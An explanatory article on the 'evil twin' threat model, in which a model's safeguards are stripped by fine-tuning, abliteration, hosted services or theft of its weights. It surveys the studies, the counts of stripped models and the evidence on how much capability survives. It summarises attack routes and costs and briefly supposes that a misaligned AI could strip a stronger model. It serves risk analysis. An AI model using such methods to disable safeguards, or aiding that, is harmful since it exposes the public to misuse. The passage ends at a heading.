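# The "evil twin" threat model: misuse of AI models whose safeguards have been removed

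## What the threat model claims

The "evil twin" threat model describes one way people could use a capable AI model to cause harm. Companies train their models to decline requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. In this threat model, someone who intends harm gets a copy of such a model and removes these safeguards. The resulting "evil twin" is as skilled as the original but refuses nothing. Its owner might use it to write scam messages or, if the model is capable enough, to plan an attack that kills a great many people.

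The name "evil twin" comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research institute in Berkeley, California. In February 2025 its researchers announced that they had removed nearly all the refusals from models made by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their post, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025), described the twin as "equally capable, but with no ethical or legal bounds". A person could ask it for help with anything from a local crime to building and deploying a bioweapon. They could also use it as an agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, to radicalize people or run cyberattacks directly.

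In the full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which followed in July, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) advised that until someone finds safeguards that survive tampering, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any model that users can retrain as the release of its evil twin too, "usable for any malicious purpose within its capabilities".

The phrase "within its capabilities" limits the claim considerably. FAR.AI claimed that whatever a model can do for a well-meaning user, it can also do for a malicious one, not that a 2025 model could take someone all the way to a working bioweapon. The February post called the evidence of actual harm mixed, because people had used models in terrorism and information operations but had plenty of ways to do the same things without AI. It predicted that this would change as models improved, and they have improved a great deal since.

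### The terms

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, what they can do, what they want and what stands in their way. Security engineers write them because they can't judge whether something is safe until they specify the attacker. For example, a bicycle lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a thief with an angle grinder.

AI developers vary in how specifically they describe potential attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker from twelve developers' safety policies. The start-up Magic specified a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Amazon's policy was fairly specific about hackers, but for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats it mentioned only "a non-subject matter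 expert". Some policies named a type of harm but no attacker. Zhang argues that test results are hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Giving a model a hundred tries at a problem, for example, assumes an attacker with more time and money than giving it five does.

FAR.AI's July paper specifies an attacker who can use a company's retraining service but has to get past the company's filters on training data and can submit only a limited amount of it. Murphy and colleagues argue that the particular crime the attacker has in mind hardly matters, because removing the model's refusals altogether is the convenient first step for any attacker, from fraudsters to terrorists.

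The obstacles an attacker faces depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a spectrum of access. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on examples they choose, while the weights stay on the company's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers hold back the training code and data.

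Safeguards are everything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are inside the model, especially refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests but does not remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and account bans. When someone downloads a model, the filters and bans stay on the company's servers. The refusal training is part of the downloaded file, and the new holder is free to alter the numbers it consists of. Writing from a counter-terrorism perspective in *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who is using it for what, whereas nobody can recall a file that strangers have already copied.

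FAR.AI meant the threat model to cover any model that users can fine-tune, including those with closed weights. Three of the four companies in its February tests kept their weights closed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a government that restricts downloads blocks one route to a stripped model but leaves open the route through companies' fine-tuning services. The word "twin" covers copies made by either route, but a copy altered through a company's own service stays on that company's servers, where the company can find it and switch it off.

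### The argument

FAR.AI's reasoning can be divided into four premises and a conclusion, although FAR.AI never set it out in numbered steps. An "unguarded copy" here means any version of a model without its safeguards, regardless of who holds it.

1. **Removal.** People can remove a model's safeguards at small cost.
2. **Retention.** The unguarded copy keeps the original's capability.
3. **Uplift.** That capability lets a person do harm they could not otherwise do, or more of it.
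4. **Actor.** People who intend such harm will obtain copies and use them.

Conclusion: whoever decides on a release should judge the model by what its unguarded copy could do.

The argument needs all four, and the easiest way to see this is to knock them out one at a time.

Anthropic's most capable models illustrate the case where nobody removes the safeguards. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. So the capability exists, and the company takes the attackers seriously. But as long as Anthropic keeps the weights secure and no outsider finds a way to retrain the model or get past its filters, there is no evil twin, and the model to worry about is the guarded one that customers use.

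Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI found a failure of retention in their own experiments. One altered copy looked like their greatest success, with a score above 93% on a test of harmful compliance and a refusal rate of 1.7%. But when they read its answers, they found that its reasoning had disappeared and the quality had dropped so badly that the copy was of little use to anyone. Their main result did not have this defect. If removing refusals always did this much damage, they would protect even a model that anyone could alter, because nobody could remove them without breaking the model.

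OpenAI tested for uplift around the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) reports that the trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company already rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it perhaps added a little in biology. The paper concludes that the release would do limited new harm. The trained model was willing and its abilities were intact, and any criminal could download the weights, but it offered little that a criminal could not already do.

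The actor premise is the hardest to picture failing, because it concerns people rather than software. But an unguarded model that could help someone sabotage a power grid might be free for anyone to download and still cause no such harm, if the few people who want to do this stick to guns and explosives because those are what they know. Bengio and colleagues make a milder point, that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and they reserve their concern for the highly motivated.

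The person who uses an unguarded copy of a model need not be the person who made it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools up to organizations with the resources of an AI developer. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result online for ordinary users to download, so removal has to be easy only for some attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced groups.

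### What follows from it

The removal and retention premises together show that tests of the guarded model measure the wrong thing. The uplift and actor premises show that this mistake has consequences. A developer can therefore adopt the rule of judging a release by its worst copy and still find nothing alarming. This happened at OpenAI, where researchers judged the release this way and found that the worst copy was not very dangerous by the standards of the day.

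Perhaps for that reason, the rule has won agreement well beyond FAR.AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues more specifically want developers to assess such a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning. Their agreement means more than most because they wrote their framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.

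They disagree with FAR.AI about closed models, which they think a developer can assess as deployed, with refusal training and monitoring in place. They admit that fine-tuning services can override a closed model's safeguards too. In the July paper, Murphy and colleagues ask developers to demonstrate, even for a closed model, that it could not cause severe harm if every safeguard failed, whenever customers can fine-tune it. On Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5, it is hard to see how that model could meet this demanding standard if the company ever opened it to fine-tuning.

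Tse and colleagues also consider society's resilience to misuse, which FAR.AI's argument leaves in the background. The other three dimensions on which they assess a release resemble the premises: where the model runs and under what oversight, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do. An unguarded copy does less damage if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for, or if software vendors patch quickly. Releasing the same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. Of the four premises, resilience fits under uplift, since an attacker gains less from the model's help when the target is better defended.

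Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI gave another reason to assume the worst before a release. They worried that developers who are reassured by seeing a model refuse every harmful request will underestimate it and take risks they would otherwise avoid. If they release the weights openly, they cannot take the model back when they discover their mistake. Murphy and colleagues proposed "evil twin evaluation", which means testing a model on the assumption that it will help with any request as well as it can.

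### What is not an evil twin

People often mention three other things in the same breath, and each lacks some part of the definition.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a guarded model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Someone who jailbreaks a company's chatbot can use the model for a conversation but has no copy of it, so the company can still read the logs, fix the weakness and close the account. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations in which the prompts that made models more willing to answer usually made their answers less competent.

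A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that complies with every request. AI companies keep such versions for testing, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if it declines to answer questions about them. There may be no technical difference between a helpful-only model and an evil twin, and the July paper uses "helpful-only" for the models that its attack produces. They differ in who holds them, which a theft could change overnight. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, but they warned that AI data centers may be unable to keep out the most sophisticated attackers.

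The last is a model with bad goals of its own, which researchers call a misaligned model. The name "evil twin" is misleading here, because the twin need not have any goals. It would help a chemistry student as readily as a poisoner, and any bad intent belongs to the person giving the instructions. Murphy and colleagues allow, though, that the attacker in their threat model might one day be a misaligned AI system that removes the safeguards from a more powerful model.

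## How safeguards are removed and who can get an unguarded copy

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and software. They later train it to refuse harmful requests, using far less material, and this doesn't remove the knowledge it already has.

Further training can undo a model's habit of refusing without removing its knowledge. People who have the weights can also edit them directly so that the model stops refusing, which researchers call abliteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use such models, traces the technique to a discovery that refusals depend on a surprisingly small part of a model's internal activity. The company's other safeguards, such as filters and account bans, stay on its servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

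In 2023, academic researchers showed that safeguards could be removed from open-weight models and, through fine-tuning services that had few defenses at the time, from hosted models. Qi and colleagues found that year that fine-tuning could damage a model's safeguards even when the user didn't intend it. Researchers at FAR.AI got similar results with GPT-4.

In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues tested an open-weight model from DeepSeek and the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers retrain: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. An automated grader scored each model's answers to harmful requests, giving credit for complying and for being specific and convincing. No model scored above 6% before the tampering, but all four scored above 80% afterward and refused very little. The researchers also looked for a type of harm that the safeguards still covered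 and found none. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered even the question it refused most often seven times.

According to the July paper by Murphy and colleagues, retraining a closed model cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Retraining an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on a data-center chip. These figures exclude the researchers' time and their expertise, which an amateur would lack. But an amateur needs less expertise once somebody has built it into software or posted the finished model online, and both have since happened.

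### Changing an open model

Someone who wants to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model needs the weights (which are free), a computer that can handle the model, and the know-how. Until late 2025, the know-how was probably the main obstacle for most people. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of who strips models and who distributes them, notes that the work used to require a real understanding of how a model works internally. In November 2025, a free tool came into use that reduced the job to a single command.

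People published about 89 models newly stripped of their safeguards each month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterward. The number of accounts that had produced at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

In May 2026 the Financial Times used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to its account, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which responded to requests about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit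 card details. The journalists' test is fairly convincing evidence that removing safeguards takes little skill, but it provides little evidence about whether the answers would have worked, because it only checked whether the models would respond.

Very little can stop a person who takes this route. The model's developer can't see what happens on a stranger's computer. Sites that host stripping tools could remove them, but GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts this one, told the Financial Times that it allows code that could be misused because of its educational and security value. The tool's developer reported stripping Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which leaves defenders little time to respond. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

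Hadley judges that safeguards are "probably removable for all open-weight models", and there is no sign that newer models are an exception. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request when Anthropic tested it without its safeguards. Researchers are working on several safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights, but those on the open-weight models that people can download today can be removed.

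### Downloading a copy that someone else stripped

Most people who want an unguarded model don't have to make one themselves. They can search Hugging Face for a model advertised as never refusing requests and download it. They need an internet connection and a computer that can run the model.

NPR found that the site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, as reported in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Other counts differ, mainly because they count different things.

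| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Abliterated models | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| 何 | Models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | Original models that someone had stripped by any technique | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of stripped models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
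| Lin and colleagues | "Uncensored" models, including some that never had safeguards | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |

The numbers from 10a Labs and from Lin and colleagues come from automated sorting. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the models, and no human checked a sample of its work. Lin and colleagues trained software to infer whether a model was uncensored, based on the models and data used to build it. They checked a random sample of 84 results and confirmed that all were uncensored. Their count is the least useful for the evil twin argument because it includes models that never had safeguards, which aren't stripped copies.

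*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) puts the total number of models on the site at more than 3 million, so the stripped models and their copies make up roughly 0.4%. This small share doesn't make them hard to find, because people search by keyword and need only one suitable model.

Of the entries that 10a Labs found, 41% are models with between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Models of this size run on a laptop and are far weaker than the best open-weight models. The thousands of entries are therefore evidence that removing safeguards is easy and popular, but they are poor evidence of how many dangerous models are in circulation, since a single copy of a very capable model would matter more than a thousand copies of a weak one.

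Download figures are also easy to misread. The tool's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to create over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. We don't know how many people downloaded them, because one person may download a model repeatedly and automated systems download models too. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, but the most popular, with over 19 million, was an ordinary model whose developer had never given it safeguards. Many people who download stripped models have lawful reasons, such as security research or generating fiction that the original model would refuse to write.

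Hugging Face sometimes removes models whose safeguards have been stripped out. 何 reports that in early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had openly advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same maker, with labels such as "unrestricted", stayed up.

Deleting one stripped model from a hosting site does little to reduce the supply, because other people have usually copied it by then. Volunteers take newly stripped models and compress them, storing each parameter less precisely so that the file fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found that volunteers had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, often in different formats and under different accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had also spread to five other platforms. Deleting the original also doesn't remove any copies people have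 saved on their own disks.

More than a thousand accounts strip safeguards from models, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. A hosting site would therefore reduce the supply more by acting against the largest copiers than by pursuing the accounts that strip models. One of the three, which had 936 models, has already disappeared from Hugging Face, although 10a Labs says further copies of those models remain elsewhere. The stripping tool's developer told NPR about work to keep the tool available if hosting sites start removing abliterated models.

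Convenience seems to matter more than the number of models available. 10a Labs also found that the number of new GitHub programs using a stripped model rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the stripping tool came out and coincided with the growth of a separate service that lets people install a model with one command. If convenience explains the rise, the trouble of getting a model to run was holding most users back in 2024.

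### Paying someone else to run it

A person without a suitable computer can pay a company to run a model whose safeguards have been removed. A start-up opened such a service in September 2026. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site summarizing a TechCrunch report, customers could query modified open-weight models through a web browser or connect their own software to them. The company says it wants to help defenders, who need to reproduce what attackers do. It lets customers add their own restrictions and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not introduced robust checks on who its customers are.

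10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including most of the well-known ones and a few uncensored ones. One of the uncensored models costs 20 cents per million tokens of input, or about several long novels. The company also commissioned its own uncensored model, and volunteers then repackaged it in 73 versions that anyone could download. At the informal end of the market, 110 of the programs that 10a Labs found on GitHub mention the messaging app Telegram, where users can exchange messages with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

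These services bear on a common objection to the premise that safeguards can be removed, which is that size protects the strongest open-weight models. The objection is partly right. A model with nearly three trillion parameters would fill about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, while a good gaming graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Nobody is going to run such a model on a home gaming computer, and removing its safeguards also takes serious hardware. This is why Tse and colleagues, in their framework for open-weight risk, expected the risk from the largest models to stay for now with well-resourced groups.

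But size only makes a model more expensive to strip the first time and to run, and the person who intends harm doesn't have to bear either cost. A company can buy or rent the machines and spread the expense over thousands of customers, each of whom needs only a browser and a means of payment. A somewhat more skilled person can rent machines by the hour from an ordinary cloud provider and load a stripped model onto them. Because people don't have to run their own copy, size mainly protects against those who can't pay or are unwilling to leave a trace.

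Some people who want an unguarded model may be unwilling to use a hosted one, and that could matter quite a lot. A customer of a hosted service doesn't hold a copy of the model, and the host, much like the original developer, can read requests, keep records, close accounts and answer a court order. Someone planning a murder may therefore prefer a small model on a private laptop to a powerful one on a stranger's server. A scammer who wants fluent emails in six languages has less to fear from a host. Hosting makes it possible again to detect and stop misuse, but the host decides whether to do so. Hadley wants legal obligations to cover the companies that run models for others, as well as the developers who release them.

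### Retraining a closed model

A person who wants to remove a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service needs an account, some money, and training data that will remove the refusals without triggering the company's checks. In 2025 those checks were weak. OpenAI screened the data that customers submitted, as did Amazon, whose cloud service let customers tune Claude, but FAR.AI's researchers got past both. Google's cloud service did not screen the data. Murphy and colleagues complained in February that developers "barely seem to be even trying", since a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks on all three closed models. They added that such a filter would not guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker.

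The complaint means that the companies were careless, and that the results from closed models depended partly on this carelessness. The developer of a closed model can add a filter at any time and apply it to every altered version at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot filter the answers of a copy on someone else's machine.

OpenAI is now closing this route by winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring products, organizations that had never used the service have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. In July, OpenAI also shut out customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job. The notice doesn't give safety as the reason. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the originals, so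 in principle a copy whose safeguards somebody had already removed could outlast the service. It would be an old model, though, because OpenAI's public guides did not list the GPT-5 family as tunable.

Google still lets customers tune its Gemini models. Google Cloud describes three ways to do it, using examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or trial and error against a score. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) refer to tuned versions of Gemini 3, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists tuning among the functions of that model, which came out in May 2026. According to the software company Tessl, businesses can also still fine-tune Claude through Amazon. In FAR.AI's 2025 tests, the strongest Claude model open to retraining was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model even then, so the Claude models that businesses can fine-tune may be much weaker than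 Anthropic's best.

It is less clear what protects these services now. The security controls that Google lists for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash cover things such as where a customer's data is stored and who holds the encryption keys. They protect the customer from outsiders, but the evil twin argument is about customers who would use a tuned model to harm others. Google's overview of tuning doesn't mention screening the training data for harmful material. Google may well screen it anyway, or filter the answers of tuned models, but the 2025 results make it unwise to assume so.

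In November 2026 Google Cloud made a more permissive version of Gemini 4 generally available for defensive cybersecurity, but Google checks customers before giving them access and allows only work it has approved in advance. A criminal who wanted this version would have to deceive Google's reviewers or break into an approved customer's account.

The premise that safeguards can be removed therefore applies more narrowly to closed models than it did when FAR.AI published its findings. It applies to models that companies let customers retrain, and one of the three companies in the original tests is withdrawing that option. Where the option remains, the company could notice the misuse each time someone uses a model they have stripped of its safeguards.

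### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove the refusal training as easily as from any open-weight model. The thief would need to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, and would then need enough hardware to run the model. Companies also keep helpful-only versions for testing, and a thief who took one of those would have no refusal training to remove.

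The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but restricted weights have leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. One of the many recipients passed the file on, and within about a week it had been posted on a public forum. The companies with the most capable models today share their weights far less freely.

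A closed model is protected from theft mostly by the company's own security. The model's size is more of an obstacle here than with open-weight models, because moving terabytes out of a data center takes time and gives staff a chance to notice. The attackers most likely to succeed are few and mostly work for governments. They might keep a stolen model to themselves, but if they or a careless insider put it online, it would permanently lose the secrecy that now protects the strongest closed models, and anyone with enough hardware could run it or rent it out.

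## Whether the copy keeps the original's capability

FAR.AI called the evil twin "equally capable". Experiments so far mostly support this for knowledge and short answers. Results for multi-step reasoning are more mixed, and hardly anyone has tested whether a stripped model can still carry out a long task by itself.

### Willingness and ability

A model that complies with every request may still answer badly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. By this definition, an attack fails if the model complies but can no longer write coherently.

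A model's ability is much harder to measure than its willingness, which researchers can measure by counting refusals. To measure ability, someone has to judge whether, say, a set of instructions for making a nerve agent would work, and few people are qualified to judge. Many studies therefore use another AI model to grade the answers, and these graders make serious mistakes. For example, a copy in Murphy and colleagues' tests scored above 93% even though it had lost its reasoning. The researchers also saw an automated jailbreak method earn a high score for harmfulness after turning a harmful question into a nearly harmless one.

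Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, measured how often graders catch errors. They had an AI model plant realistic mistakes, such as a wrong temperature or solvent, in good answers to questions about chemical weapons. A grader that looked for technical keywords lowered its score for only 10.5% of the mistakes. A grader that compared each stage of a procedure with a reference answer caught 50.9%.

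Researchers usually get around this problem by testing a model on harmless questions with known answers, before and after removing its safeguards. This assumes a copy that still solves ordinary chemistry problems would do about as well on harmful ones. The assumption is reasonable because both kinds of problem draw on much of the same knowledge, but it would overstate the danger of a model that knew a lot of chemistry and very little about weapons.

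A model can also become much more willing to comply with unsafe requests without achieving much more. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

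### The cost of a jailbreak

Much of the evidence that getting around refusals makes a model worse comes from jailbreak prompts, which leave the model itself unchanged. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a definition. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when someone jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

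For example, a model that normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% under a jailbreak has a tax of 50%. The 45% counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so the tax measures how good its answers are separately from how often it refuses.

Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with known answers that a model would refuse, so they taught Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They then tried eight ways of getting answers, most of them jailbreak prompts. The worst prompt cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, and a method's success at getting answers did not predict how good the answers would be.

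Fine-tuning, one of the eight methods, undid the refusals with little loss of accuracy. This was a favorable case because the fine-tuning data consisted of proper answers in the subject the model had just learned to refuse. An attacker who wants a model to help with everything has to undo refusals in many more subjects.

More recent models lose much less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering, and only about 2% with the most effective jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making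 a model's answers worse.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size when they compared Llama models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The results probably differ because the studies used different jailbreaks. Of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues tried, 19 hid the question in a cipher, and stronger models are better at deciphering. In the earlier study, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most had another AI model rewrite the question, and even a very capable model can't recover details lost in the rewriting.

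The jailbreak tax matters to the evil twin argument mainly because an unguarded copy avoids it. A jailbreak has to disguise each request to get it past the safeguards, and the disguise often makes the request harder to follow. Someone with an unguarded copy can ask in plain language. This used to be a strong reason to go to the trouble of getting a copy, but it becomes a weaker one as the tax on the best models approaches zero.

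### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can do lasting damage. Murphy and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 academic subjects, before and after their attack. Three scored about as well afterward as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning the researchers tried.

OpenAI's researchers had more success with gpt-oss. Wallace et al. rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly 0% while it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers don't have, but those methods may not be necessary. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 found that an expert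 could cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with about 10 hours of work and less than $500 of computing. The evaluators judged that the altered model had kept nearly all its capabilities.

Another FAR.AI study is less favorable to the claim that the twin is equally capable. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes to measure the "safety gap", the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. The altered models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But on ordinary trivia questions with written answers, graded by an AI model, fine-tuned copies usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, although the loss was smaller in larger models.

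The multiple-choice test missed this loss because Dombrowski and colleagues looked at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a model could pass even if it had become bad at writing answers. The MMLU scores in the July paper by Murphy and colleagues could hide a similar loss. The gpt-oss result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested that model at its highest reasoning setting.

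Even so, the average quality of fine-tuned copies understates what an attacker can get. A person who ruins a model can delete it and start again, perhaps with better examples. FAR.AI's researchers similarly set aside their 93% copy and reported results for one that still gave detailed answers. Once someone has made a good copy, other people can download it, so the best available copy is a better guide to the danger than the typical one.

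Fine-tuning can also make a copy more capable than the original. When Wallace et al. trained gpt-oss further on biology, its scores on many biology tests rose, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the subject. An attacker with enough expertise and money could do the same, and calling the copy "equally capable" would then understate its abilities.

### Abliterated copies

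Abliteration involves no further training, so poor training examples can't degrade the copy. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliterated models answered the trivia questions about as well as the originals. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, before and after their refusals were removed. No score changed by more than 2.1 points. Four of the six models scored slightly higher afterward, which suggests that most of the differences were noise.

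Abliterated models have done worse on problems that take several steps to solve. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports results for four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and especially hard reasoning problems. With two exceptions, abliteration lowered their scores, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The paper suggests that the internal activity behind a model's refusals partly overlaps with the activity it uses for other work, so removing the refusals also disturbs that work.

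The abliteration method also makes a large difference. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Abliteration harmed mathematics more than general knowledge or common sense. Depending on the tool and the model, scores on grade-school word problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points, which was more than a quarter of that model's original score. Two of the tools caused average losses of less than 0.3 points across three models.

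These results are fairly consistent with each other if abliteration leaves knowledge intact but sometimes disrupts long chains of reasoning. The MMLU test on the six models let them write only the letter of their answer, so it could not have detected a problem with reasoning. A math word problem takes several calculations in a row, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

An attacker may not notice the damage. Some abliteration tools try to limit it by checking how much the edit changes the very beginning of the model's answers to harmless prompts. In the 2026 study, Young found that a model could pass this check and still lose capability. To detect the loss, users must test the model's capability before and after the edit, and someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse may not do so.

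### Changes in judgment

Exams also can't show whether a stripped model makes different decisions from the original when there is no clear right answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tests this with a simulated investment fund, where AI analysts write briefs about a company and AI experts debate its prospects. A model playing the fund's research director then bets on whether the share price will rise or fall.

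Fafuła kept the briefs and debates fixed and changed only the model that made the final decision. The four models were Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and an abliterated copy of each. Each model made five separate decisions about each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, 21,600 decisions in all.

Fafuła had the models predict share prices a week ahead because doing so is close to guessing a coin flip. No model could do well through skill, so a consistent difference between an original and its copy had to come from a difference in inclination. The task also gave the models nothing to refuse, and the two originals completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing any. The results therefore can't be explained by abliteration freeing the models to express opinions they had been suppressing.

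Both abliterated copies made predictions that were more optimistic than their originals' but no better. The Gemma copy bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen copy 7.4 points more often. The market rose over the period as a whole, but the copies' predictions were also more optimistic in the weeks when it fell.

The models also rated their confidence in each decision on a scale from 0 to 1. Abliteration raised Qwen's average confidence by 0.109 and lowered Gemma's by 0.008, a tiny but consistent change. When asked to criticize their own decisions, both abliterated copies used fewer words that express uncertainty than the originals did.

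The copies followed instructions nearly as well as the originals, so general damage doesn't seem to be the explanation. The Qwen copy matched its original on every instruction-following check. The Gemma copy was slightly less precise. When it had to name an event that would change its decision, it gave a concrete price or level 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the original.

The optimism result deserves more trust than the others because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. Fafuła found the reversal in confidence only in later analysis. Fafuła had also predicted that abliteration would make very unsure decisions rarer, but there were hardly any such decisions to begin with. One person made both abliterated copies, and the models performed a single task in a single role, in Polish, so it is unclear whether a stripped model would also be more optimistic about its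 chances of, for example, breaking into a company's network. If it were, it might persist with a plan that the original would have doubted. That could make it less useful to a careful criminal, but more dangerous if a reckless one used it.

The abliterated Gemma that Fafuła tested came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions the model received. Fafuła discarded the first results and repeated the run with the correct file. An earlier pilot had used models that different people had compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not hold up with uncompressed models. Many circulating copies are compressed, so a downloaded copy may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to its refusals.

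### Long tasks

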